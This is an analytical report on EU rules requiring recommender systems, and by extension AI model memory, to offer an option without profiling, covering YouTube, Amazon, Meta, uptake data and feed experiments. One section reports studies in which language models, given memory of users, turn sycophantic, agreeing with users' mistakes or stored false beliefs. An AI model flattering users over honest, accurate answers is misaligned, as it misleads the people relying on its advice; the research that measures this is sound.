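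The two controls can also work together. A user could set a lasting preference and make exceptions for single chats, turning memory on to plan a holiday or off to discuss a friend. When such a chat ended, the assistant would return to the setting the user had chosen. The judge objected that Meta's apps returned to the setting Meta had chosen. Having both controls makes an assistant more complicated, and it would have to show whether memory is on in the current chat. Otherwise a user might assume that an exception made for an earlier chat still applied.

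## What service remains when personalisation is off

Even if a control is easy to find and remembers the user's choice, the service that remains may be poor. Article 38 requires an option without profiling, but a company could satisfy its wording by offering a version that few people would want. It may have a financial reason to do so. EDRi points out that YouTube shows more adverts the longer people watch, so an option that holds their attention less well could cost Google money.

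### YouTube's empty home page

EDRi examined YouTube's website and Android app in February 2026 for a complaint it filed the following month. It found that users had to switch off YouTube History, the feature that lets them find videos they have already watched, to get recommendations without profiling. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the app, and no step mentioned an option without profiling. During the process, YouTube warned users that the change might "limit or disable more personalised experiences across Google services". The home page then went blank except for a prompt to turn the history back on, which took two clicks.

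Google could have filled the blank page. EDRi suggested a hand-picked list of popular videos, or the videos other people had watched most in the past hour, day or week. YouTube still recommended videos beside the one the user was playing, presumably without profiling. Article 38 requires an option without profiling for each recommender system, and a page that recommends nothing is hard to describe as a version of a recommender system. Some people may still like an empty page because it gives them nothing to scroll through.

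Users also need not lose their history, because YouTube could store a list of the videos they watched without using it to predict anything. EDRi claims that users lose even the entries already in their history. This is doubtful, because one objection in the complaint is that YouTube only ever offers to "pause" the history, which suggests that the old entries survive.

In The Brussels Times' *YouTube accused in EU of having 'manipulative' homepage*, YouTube replied that users could get recommendations without profiling from topic channels, the Subscriptions tab and individual channels' pages, and that they could turn profiling on or off. The Subscriptions tab is reasonable for someone who wants to see only the channels they follow, but it leaves the home page empty. The Dutch judge in the Meta case refused to accept a search page as a substitute for a missing version of Reels. If the European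 Commission reasoned the same way, it would not accept YouTube's other pages as a substitute for the empty home page.

When EDRi (2026) announced the complaint, it asked for "a genuine replacement for the default option" and for fines large enough to deter. It filed with the Belgian regulator and expected the case to pass to Ireland, where Google has its European base. No investigation of YouTube on this point was public by early December 2026. EDRi and its partners noted that the Irish regulator took about 13 months to open its investigations into Meta after a similar complaint. A similar delay here would last until April 2027.

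Ireland may also be the wrong place to decide what belongs on the home page. EDRi's objection to the blank page rests mainly on Article 38, which only the Commission can enforce, so EDRi proposed that the Commission examine the case as well. The Commission told The Brussels Times that it was aware of the complaint and would act if it suspected a breach that needed further investigation.

### Amazon's case against the option

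EDRi blames YouTube for building a poor alternative. Amazon argued in court that an alternative without profiling is bound to be poor. It asked the General Court to annul its store's designation as a very large platform, or at least to exempt it from Article 38 and the duty to publish a repository of adverts. Amazon argued that without profiling, customers could not easily find the products most likely to interest them, and that small sellers would suffer because it would have to promote better-known companies instead. The General Court dismissed the whole action on 19 November 2025.

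The court reasoned that Article 38 does not prevent customers from using profiled recommendations, and that those who try the alternative and dislike it can go back. It concluded that the article "cannot harm consumers" and that the extra choice might help to protect them. This is convincing for a shopper who loses nothing by switching, but less so for a YouTube viewer who has to give up their history to switch, because going back later does not make up for the weeks without it.

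The court ruled more narrowly on small sellers, holding that even if the rule favoured large companies, it would not infringe Amazon's own freedom to conduct a business. It added that large companies can make niche products too, so a system that promotes niche products does not necessarily favour small sellers. But a small seller with one unusual product may depend on recommendations far more than a large company with a thousand products. The court did not decide whether the rule harms such sellers.

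Amazon also relied on its freedom of expression. The court accepted that Article 38 restricts how a marketplace presents products to people who choose the option without profiling, but found the restriction justified, partly because the company can still decide how to present products to them. The lack of a quality standard may have encouraged YouTube to leave a page blank, but it also gave the court a reason to uphold the rule. A law that dictated what an unprofiled page or answer must contain would interfere more with a company's freedom and would need a stronger justification.

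The judges gave the legislature wide discretion and would have rejected the rule only if it were manifestly inappropriate. The judgment is therefore better evidence that the rule is lawful than that it works well. It is also not final, because Amazon has appealed, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission won the case but has appealed too, because it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of these provisions. If that argument succeeds, the higher court may never consider whether the option harms shoppers.

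### Whether the user of an assistant can go back

If someone turns off an assistant's memory in January and turns it back on in June, what they get back depends on whether the company kept the notes. If it did, they get roughly what they had, though some notes may be out of date, such as one about a sore knee that has since healed. If the company deleted the notes, the memory will be empty. The General Court's reasoning would then hold only in form, because the user could turn memory back on but could not get back the service they had before.

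A feed also starts from nothing if the company deletes the user's profile, but it can build a new one by recording what the user watches. An assistant depends more on what people tell it, and they may have forgotten what they said or may not want to describe a divorce or an illness again. Deletion is less final if the old chats survive, because the assistant can make new notes from them, as ChatGPT may do when a user turns its memory back on.

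The final version of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, kept the draft's objection to building a profile while profiling is off. It also advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the profiled one. The prompt on YouTube's blank page seems to be such a nudge.

An assistant that followed this advice would have learned nothing about the user between January and June. That gap is a fair result of the user's choice, but it would be unfair for the user to lose everything from before January as well. A company can prevent that loss by treating "stop using this" and "delete this" as separate requests. Storing unused notes for ever would conflict with the principle of data minimisation, so when the user switches memory off, the company could ask whether to keep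 the notes for a stated period or delete them. It could also offer a copy to download first.

Switching personalisation back on cannot undo every harm. A shopper who sees dull products for an evening loses a little time, but someone whose assistant no longer accounts for their nut allergy could follow a dangerous recipe before noticing.

### The "equivalent" service in the Digital Markets Act

Another EU law, the *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022), does set a standard for the service that remains. It regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. A gatekeeper generally needs a user's consent before combining that user's personal data from different services. The DMA's recitals call for a "less personalised but equivalent" alternative for people who refuse.

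Under Recital 37, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DMA 37*, the alternative should not be different or worse unless the loss of quality is "a direct consequence" of the company being unable to process the data or sign the user in. The European Commission and EDPB (2025) devoted a section of their joint draft guidelines to this requirement.

Recital 37 of the DMA offers a way to tell an unavoidable loss from one that the company chose, which Article 38 of the DSA does not. YouTube's home page would fail this test, because YouTube could show a list of popular videos without any data about the viewer. The loss of the history would fail it too. The test applies only by analogy, because EDRi complained under the DSA and the DMA's rule concerns data from different services.

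For an assistant, "equivalent" could mean that the company gives everyone the same model, tools and speed, so that answers differ only because some draw on notes about the user. The exception for direct consequences allows that difference. "Equivalent" cannot mean that answers are equally good with and without memory, because memory would then be pointless.

A company could exploit the exception, for example by storing the list of old chats and the memory in a single system. Switching off the memory might then break the list, and the company could call that loss a direct consequence. Regulators would therefore have to ask whether a function inherently needs the profile, regardless of how the company built it.

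### What an assistant falls back on

Time order is the obvious fallback for a feed without profiling, because every post has a date. It favours accounts that post often, but users can understand it and check it by reading the dates. EDRi praises PeerTube, an open-source video platform, for letting people choose between the newest, the most popular and the most liked videos. All three are simple rules that users can compare.

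An assistant has no dated posts to sort. If someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, the assistant has to choose how long and how technical its answer should be, and whether to recommend a doctor at the start or the end. With personalisation off, these choices depend on the company's instructions and on training with feedback pooled from many people, which tends to favour what most of them liked. Users have no date or vote count to show them how the company arrived at these defaults.

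The average may also underrepresent the people who rely on the shared model most. Those who refuse personalisation are probably more likely than others to opt out of training as well, which would give them less influence on the model.

A simple example shows who loses. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users like short answers and 40 like long ones, and that an answer serves a user only if it has the length they like. The shared model cannot tell the two groups apart. If it writes a short answer with probability p, the expected number of users it serves is:

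60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p

This number is highest when p is 1, so the model does best by giving everyone short answers, which serves 60 users. If it varied its answers to match the population, with short ones 60% of the time, it would serve only 52. Memory and declared preferences can both do better:

| Arrangement | Served among the 60 who like short answers | Served among the 40 who like long answers | Total |
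|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, always short | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Shared model, short 60% of the time | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Memory that is always right | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Memory that is right 90% of the time | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Short answers, but half of the 40 ask for long ones | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Short answers, but all of the 40 ask for long ones | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose 60 of 100 users like short answers, 40 like long ones, and the assistant gives everyone short answers when memory is off. If memory is always right, switching it off makes no difference to the 60, but the other 40 never get the length they want. A company that looked only at the average would see a 60% success rate and miss that all the failures fell on the same group.

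A single declared preference can fix this. If each of the 40 writes "give me detailed answers" once and the company stores the sentence, the assistant serves all 100 users without inferring anything about them. If only a fraction d of the 40 do so, it serves 60 + 40d users. Memory that is right 90% of the time serves 90, so declared preferences do better when d exceeds 0.75, which means more than 30 of the 40 write the instruction. Many people would never think to write one, so an assistant could offer a choice between short and detailed answers when the user switches personalisation off, much as PeerTube offers its three orders.

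Correcting a shared model's defaults becomes harder as the number of preferences grows. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of five independent preferences. A model that follows the majority on all five suits only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of users in every respect. The average user differs from the majority on two and would need to write two instructions, which is manageable. But people also have tastes that they cannot put into words, or that change with the subject, such as wanting long answers about their health and short ones about dinner. Memory has an advantage there, so users who refuse it give something up even if the company treats them fairly.

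### Losses that a company adds

Other losses happen because a company ties memory to something else, which is called bundling. The table separates the two kinds of loss for an assistant, assuming the user's declared preferences still apply.

| What the user loses by switching personalisation off | Does it follow from having no memory? |
|---|---|
| Answers that allow for a remark made in passing months ago | Yes |
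| Guesses about tastes the user never stated | Yes |
| Continuity on a long project from one chat to the next | Yes, unless the user saves or attaches a description of it |
| Custom instructions | No, because following them requires no inference |
| The list of old chats | No, because showing it requires storage but no profile |
| Help that requires a look at today's calendar | No, because the assistant can read the calendar and keep nothing |
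| The best model, voice or file uploads | No |

Google's Keep activity setting makes training a condition of using Gemini's Tasks agent. An agent has to keep some record of a task until it finishes. It does not need to keep that record for months afterwards or have Google train on it, so those conditions are Google's choice.

Comparing a long-standing user's account with a new one can show whether switching personalisation off removes more than it needs to. New users have given the assistant nothing to remember, but they can still use its model, voice and file uploads. Any feature that works on the first day therefore cannot depend on memory. If it stops working when a long-standing user on the same plan switches personalisation off, the company has added that loss. A company could hide such losses by making the service worse for new users too, but that would drive customers away.

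A new user's first day is a poor guide to functions that need stored material, such as searching old chats, because there is nothing yet to search. A tester could instead ask whether such a function can work with only the current request, the user's declared preferences and material the user has chosen to open. A search box that lists the chats containing the word "physiotherapist" would pass, but an assistant would fail if it read the same chats unasked to infer what the user might like.

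Testers could also switch each setting separately. Four settings, for memory, chat history, training and connected apps, give 16 combinations, and all of them should work unless the company can explain why one function needs another. The company can still spare users 16 choices by providing a single personalisation switch that leaves the other three settings alone. Another test is to switch personalisation off for a week and then on again. The user should get back everything except what the assistant would have learned during that week.

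It is harder to judge whether a company may reserve the version without profiling for paying subscribers, or allow free users fewer messages if they refuse profiling. Processing costs don't justify either restriction, because the notes kept by memory make each prompt longer and therefore slightly more expensive to process. A better argument is that profiled adverts pay for the free version. Recital 37 of the DMA seems to leave little room for this argument, since a limit on messages results from lost income and not directly from the missing data. The company could also sell adverts chosen by topic, as OpenAI did when it first brought adverts to ChatGPT in Europe. If such adverts earned too little to pay for a free assistant, legislators would have to decide whether a company may charge people for not being profiled, which comparing accounts would not answer.

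## How many people switch, and what changes when they do

There appears to be no public figure for the share of EU users who choose a feed without profiling, more than three years after Article 38 began to apply to the largest platforms. Researchers know more about what happens to people who switch, because they have assigned thousands of users to different feeds and compared the groups. In studies of AI assistants, they have mostly looked at how memory changes the answers, and much less at how it affects the people who read them.

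### The missing figure

The European Commission seems to lack the figure too. According to Fabbri, it invited bids in August 2025 for research into "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including how often they switch to a recommender system without profiling. By then, the first designated platforms had been required to offer such an option for two years.

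Very large services might be expected to report how many people switch in the risk assessments they publish. Snap's assessment for 2025 lists the option to disable personalised recommendations among its safety measures, but the summary in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) doesn't give the number of people who use it. Snapchat had more than 93 million monthly users in the EU, so 1% would be nearly a million people. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that Meta's and TikTok's assessments also describe many safety measures but give little data on whether they work. Outsiders cannot easily collect this data themselves, because independent research depends on the platforms' cooperation, as *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Dutch parliament, points out.

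The Netherlands should be the best place to find out how many people switch, because Meta has had to remember Dutch users' choice of feed since January 2026. But no count appears to be public there either. Fabbri ends his account of the case by asking whether users will use the control they have won.

A published figure would also need a definition of uptake. If ten of every 100 users try a chronological feed, four still have it a month later, and those four do half their scrolling there, a company could report uptake of 10%, 4% or 2%. The definition matters for Meta's older figures, if Meta ever publishes them. Its apps used to return to the profiled feed whenever they were closed, so a count of people who kept a non-profiled feed would have been zero, regardless of how many wanted to keep one.

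### Clues from other controls

TikTok does report figures for a related control, which filters out particular words or hashtags. By March 2025, 2,619,937 users in the EU had used it. That would be less than 6% of TikTok's EU users even if it had only the 45 million required for designation as a very large online platform. Chapman and Steinberg object that such a total doesn't show whether the filter works.

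Internal company documents made public in American lawsuits over harm to teenagers contain lower figures. Often, fewer than 2% of minors used Meta's and TikTok's safety tools, such as screen-time and parental controls, and Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. At Snap, reportedly only 0.33% of teenagers used Family Center, which lets parents see and restrict parts of a teenager's account. The Knight-Georgetown Institute quotes an internal description of Family Center as something to "point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

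These figures are poor substitutes for the missing one. Most of the documents come from the plaintiffs' side and concern the United States. Teenagers also have reasons to avoid a tool that limits their time or lets their parents watch, and switching off profiling does neither. The figures do show that a company can offer a control for years while almost nobody uses it, and that the company can know in advance that this will happen.

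A much higher figure comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked American users in July 2023 which feed they had been using. About 24% named the chronological feed (the "Following" tab) and 76% the ranked one (the "For you" tab), which was the default. The participants were members of a survey panel who used X at least several times a month, and those on the chronological feed were more likely to have a college education and to use X for news. Some probably chose it to follow events in order rather than to avoid profiling. Even so, the 24% suggests that more than a few users want an alternative to a ranked feed.

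### Turning ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in *Science* in 2023. During the 2020 US election campaign, they worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise it, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

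That result could mean that ranking has little political influence, or that its influence remains after the ranking stops. Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching ranking on and off in an experiment on X, which they ran without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after. The researchers compared those who switched feeds with those who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed and the 3,759 who had been using the ranked one.

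The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Effect of turning ranking on | Effect of turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
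| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to ranking called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. The difference is modest but notable after seven weeks of using a slightly different app. The effect seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents. A small sample is unlikely to explain why switching from ranking to the chronological feed had no effect, since that group was three times as large.

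About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers counted everyone according to their assigned feed, so the others dilute the estimates a little. Participants who had to change feeds, in either direction, dropped out only slightly more often (22.7%) than those who could stay on their usual feed (20.9%).

However, the experiment changed more than profiling. The ranked feed showed posts that averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and it showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. A feed that ranked posts by overall popularity, without profiling the reader, might also show more much-liked posts and less news. The results therefore apply to a chronological feed of followed accounts, which is what Meta offers, and are little guide to a popularity feed like TikTok's. To isolate the effect of profiling,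 researchers would have to order the same set of posts by popularity for some users and by each user's predicted interests for others.

### Whether switching off undoes the effect

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that switching ranking on influenced people's views and that switching it off did not reverse the effect. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested, because nobody was randomly assigned to have ranking switched on and later off. The people whose ranking was switched on had chosen to avoid it, while most of those whose ranking was switched off had kept the default. The results held when the researchers adjusted for differences in age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may still differ in less visible ways, such as how much control people want.

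A direct test would be to turn ranking on for a group of chronological-feed users for seven weeks, then return a random half of them to the chronological feed. If that half's views drifted back and the other half's did not, switching ranking off would have undone the effect.

Turning ranking off would probably not undo its effects, at least not quickly. People whose ranking was turned on began to follow more conservative activists, and they would keep seeing those accounts in a chronological feed. After the seven-week experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent it with ranking on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed, a relative increase of 60%. Turning ranking off produced no comparable change in whom people followed.

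A chronological feed can comply with Article 38 and still reflect an old profile. The user may have followed accounts that the platform recommended by profiling, and the feed still shows posts from those accounts, now sorted by date. A user who wanted a fresh start would have to review the accounts they follow as well as change the feed. A platform could help by marking the accounts that the user first found through a recommendation, though Article 38 does not require this.

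### Memory and agreement with the user

Most research on assistant memory concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. The study closest to ordinary use is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and the researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

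They then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had made a mistake. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of the cases they checked.

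| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information about the user | Change with a memory profile | Change with the actual conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |

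For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts. If so, a company could reduce the problem by changing the instruction while keeping the memory. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of the increase may come from the length of the prompt.

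The first column matters as much for a personalisation switch as the increases do, because even with no information about the user, the models failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% to 73% of cases. Turning memory off may get someone franker advice from some models, but the shared model's own tendency to agree remains.

The students also compared explanations of American political topics that two of the models wrote with and without access to the students' conversations. Access moved the explanations closer to a student's politics by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those politics. Because the effect depends on that inference, it is much closer to profiling than the general rise in flattery is.

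*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that, unlike advice about personal conflicts, have certain answers, and on moral dilemmas on which most people agree. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user makes a plausible mistake. They fed these conversations into three commercial memory systems and then asked five models the question in a new chat. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without history switched to the user's mistaken answer.

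With GPT-5.2, this happened on 41.2% of the moral questions when the memory system Mem0 supplied its notes, and on 5.7% when the model could read the whole earlier conversation. Accuracy fell to 55.7% on questions with only two possible answers, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On science and medicine the rates were 3.5% and 1.1%. With Zep, a rival memory system, the rate on the moral questions was 18.1%. Any single figure for "the effect of memory" is therefore misleading, because the effect depends on the subject and on how the company builds its memory.

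The errors seem to arise when the software writes its notes. If a user claims something false and the assistant corrects it, the system may store the claim without the correction. Mem0's rate barely changed when the assistant had argued with the user, but fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes or storing a summary of the whole exchange.

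Memory can also improve answers. When the user in the stored conversation was right and the model had at first been wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral cases and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. In the scientific cases, reading the full conversation corrected the model about as often (40%). The models appear to follow what they are given about the user, whether it is true or false.

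### Useful and useless memories

A stored fact can be accurate but irrelevant to a request. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once nearly drowned while diving and now asks for documentaries about the deep sea. Models responded with warnings about the user's fear of deep water, although watching a documentary involves no diving.

The researchers tested 18 models on 500 combinations of stored facts and new requests. In 200, the facts were irrelevant to the request. In another 200, the facts included a belief or trait of the user that should not have affected the answer. The remaining 100 required the model to use the stored facts, so that a model could not look safe just by ignoring them all.

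| Model | Used irrelevant facts | Deferred to stored beliefs or traits | Missed useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers searched for requests that caused failures, and a model failed a harmful case if any of its three answers was bad. If every failed case contained just one bad answer, a model with the median failure rate of 53% could have given bad answers only 18% of the time. The test is better suited to comparing models, and companies have since released newer models.

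The figures still give some idea of what a user gains and loses by switching memory off. Pulipaka and colleagues found that failures from stored beliefs fell substantially without memory, though some remained. But the user would have to restate every fact in the 100 cases where memory was useful. With memory on, Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used the right facts in 98 of those cases. A user who mainly wants help with projects could reasonably keep memory on, while one who mainly wants a second opinion could turn it off.

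An assistant could also keep memory on but use less of it. The researchers tried a filter that passed on only the notes most similar in meaning to the new request. At its strictest, the filter reduced irrelevant use from 50% to zero and deference to beliefs from 88% to 14%. But it also made the models miss useful facts in 97% of the cases that needed them. Having a separate model choose the relevant notes reduced irrelevant use only to 31% and left deference almost unchanged. Relevance is probably the wrong test for a false belief, since a user's mistaken idea about vaccines is highly relevant to a question about vaccines.

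Other researchers have begun to study what should take priority over memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) concerns assistants that rely on a stored belief when the task needs evidence or more recent information. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) concerns conflicts between what an assistant has inferred from a user's history and what the user is asking for now. Following the history in such cases would be especially hard to defend, because the assistant would be putting its guess ahead of a preference the user had stated.

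### Satisfaction and emotional reliance

None of these experiments shows whether people are happier with memory on. Jain and colleagues asked students whether an explanation matched their politics, not which explanation they preferred or found more useful. The other two teams tested models on invented users. The studies also didn't measure whether memory makes people rely on an assistant emotionally, for instance by turning to it instead of friends.

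User satisfaction would be an awkward measure in any case. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreeable behaviour raised users' trust in a model that was otherwise less friendly. If memory makes an assistant more flattering, the flattery may both worsen its advice and raise its ratings from users. A good experiment would therefore ask users how satisfied they were and also have other people judge the answers without knowing which ones used memory.

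The evidence on reliance consists largely of extreme cases. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced, during a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. The case shows how far a model's agreement can go, but not what memory contributed, because the model could already draw on earlier messages in the same conversation. A personalisation switch would not normally change that.

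To measure reliance, researchers could ask a few thousand people to use the same assistant for several months, with memory turned on for a randomly chosen half. They could compare the two groups on how much time people spend with the assistant, how they feel when it is unavailable and how often they see friends. Two weeks would be too short, because in that time the assistant would store little that a user would miss.

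### Two explanations for low use

If a company published a figure showing that 2% or 3% of users had switched, it would probably conclude that people want personalisation. That is a fair inference about many products, because people who dislike a feature and can turn it off in a few seconds usually do. Profiled feeds also show people things they like. The experiments offer some support, since users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram once their feeds became chronological.

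Critics would draw the opposite conclusion. Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) complained that Meta had made its non-profiled option counter-intuitive and did not let users set it as the default. EU DisinfoLab (2025) argued that the option's obscure position and repeated resets "inevitably" discouraged people from choosing it. Neither argument is based on a count of users, so "inevitably" is too strong. But such obstacles could plausibly discourage people, and companies have a motive to create them. Chapman and Steinberg describe internal documents in which TikTok's managers accepted screen-time tools only if the tools reduced use by no more than 5%.

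Low uptake is consistent with any of these explanations. Uptake is roughly the share of people who want the option, multiplied by the share of those who know it exists and the share of those who manage to turn it on and keep it on. If 3% of users want a non-profiled feed and all of them know about it, turn it on and keep it on, uptake is 3%. If 40% want one, 30% of those know about it and 25% of those turn it on and keep it on, uptake is also 3% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25).

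People may also want some control over their profile without wanting to lose it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Many steered their feeds by behaving in ways they expected the system to detect, such as quickly skipping videos they normally enjoyed in order to get more variety. Such people would appear in the statistics as satisfied users who never touched the settings, even though they are dissatisfied with parts of the feed. A switch that removed the whole profile would not give them what they want. A user who tells an AI assistant to "stop bringing up my knee" is in much the same position.

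Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, built a short-video platform where people could use sliders to set their topics and how varied their videos were. Such a platform lets a researcher compare several controls side by side, but it cannot reproduce years of habit on a real account, and participants who have just had the controls explained to them will know that they exist.

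### Evidence that would decide between them

The clearest test would be to vary the default at random among new users. Suppose that a share s of people keep whatever setting they are given, and that a share w of everyone else chooses the non-profiled option. The number of people without profiling would then be:

Profiled default: (1 − s)w

Non-profiled default: s + (1 − s)w

The difference between the two results is s, the effect of the default. If 5% of people are without profiling under the profiled default and 85% under the unprofiled default, then s is 80%, and a quarter of the people who make a choice refuse profiling (0.05 ÷ 0.20). If the figures are 5% and 10%, s is only 5%, and about 95% of the people who make a choice accept profiling. A company that uses only the profiled default sees 5% in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

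The calculation assumes that the default does not change the minds of people who do choose, although some may take it as a recommendation. It also doesn't show what people who don't choose want. Some don't care, and some don't know that they have a choice. A company could learn more by asking another random group, with no default, to try both versions for a week and then pick one. These results would make it much easier to decide which default the law should require, though they wouldn't settle the question.

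Meta may already have useful data, because about 4% of Dutch users kept the old design until mid-March 2026. If Meta selected them roughly at random, it could compare the share of them who chose the non-profiled feed with the share of other Dutch users who did. It would have to count people as well as viewing time, because a choice that lasts increases the time spent without profiling even if no more people make it. If a larger share chose the feed under the new design, that would suggest the old design had put people off. If the shares were similar, the design would look less important, though users might not have heard about the change.

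For assistants, the equivalent figure would be the share of users who turn memory off. The companies' help pages include instructions for doing this but no figures on how many people do. A useful report would separate people who never had memory on, people who turned it off and people who use temporary chats, with figures by country and by default setting. It would also need to show how many people who turned memory off later turned it back on, and whether they did so after a prompt from the company.

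### From feeds to assistants

Researchers have watched thousands of people use real feeds for weeks, but they changed several features at once rather than personalisation alone. In studies of assistants, researchers could add or remove a memory profile and leave the rest of the request unchanged, but they mostly observed what the models wrote and not what people did afterwards.

The effect of defaults is the finding most likely to carry over to assistants, because it depends on how people treat settings rather than on what the software produces. Memory may be easier to notice than a ranked feed, since an assistant sometimes tells users that it has saved something or mentions a fact from months ago. This could lead more people to look for the switch, though fewer of them could end up using it if they find the memory helpful.

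The political results on X carry over poorly to AI assistants. They depended on what one platform promoted in the summer of 2023, and they moved people in one direction. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the assistant moved towards each user's own politics, so if it affected users at all, it would move liberals and conservatives further apart. Turning memory off would probably do little for someone worried about being pushed towards an owner's opinions, because those opinions would be in the shared model or the company's instructions.

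It is harder to say whether an assistant's memory would still affect users after they turned it off. People who switched on X's ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found there. An assistant's user might similarly keep a custom instruction the assistant suggested, or a career plan it wrote based on its profile of them. Turning memory off would remove neither, and if the user pasted the plan into a new chat, the old profile would shape the answers again.

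## Checking that the switch does what it says

People who turn profiling off usually have to take the company's word that it has stopped. They may notice fewer videos about their hobby, but they cannot see whether the system still uses their age or last year's viewing to choose the rest. The European Commission, outside researchers and the auditors that very large services must hire could all check this. So far, they have published more about whether the option exists than about whether it is free of profiling.

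### The Commission's cases against three online shops

The European Commission has cited the duty to offer a non-profiled option in cases against AliExpress, Temu and Shein. The AliExpress case came first, in March 2024. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists ten articles that the company may have breached, including Article 38.

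AliExpress settled this part of the case in June 2025 by offering commitments that the Commission made binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), shoppers with or without an account must get a "user-friendly option" to make choices about personalisation in each recommender system. The commitments last five years, and breaking one counts as breaching the DSA. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on whether AliExpress keeps them. The Commission can reopen the case if AliExpress breaks a commitment, if it gave misleading information or if the facts change materially.

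The settlement may have given shoppers a control sooner than a contested decision would have, but it meant the Commission never had to decide what information a recommendation without profiling may use. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that the promise about personalisation sets no objective and measurable goal. The criticism is fair, because a slider that only reduced personalisation would satisfy the published wording, although Article 38 would still require a version without profiling. The trustee can easily confirm that a control exists, but has no published standard for judging whether it works.

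| Shop | Case opened | Fine | State of the point about the non-profiled option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | €550 million in July 2026, for failures in assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | Settled by commitments in June 2025 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million in May 2026, for failures in assessing the same kind of risk | Open |
| Shein | 17 February 2026 | None | Open |

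None of the three cases has led to a fine over the non-profiled option. Both fines involved recommender systems, but for a different reason. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) says that AliExpress had not properly assessed how its recommendations and adverts helped to spread illegal products. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a similar finding about Temu. A shop could fix this by keeping unsafe toys out of its recommendations while still profiling every customer.

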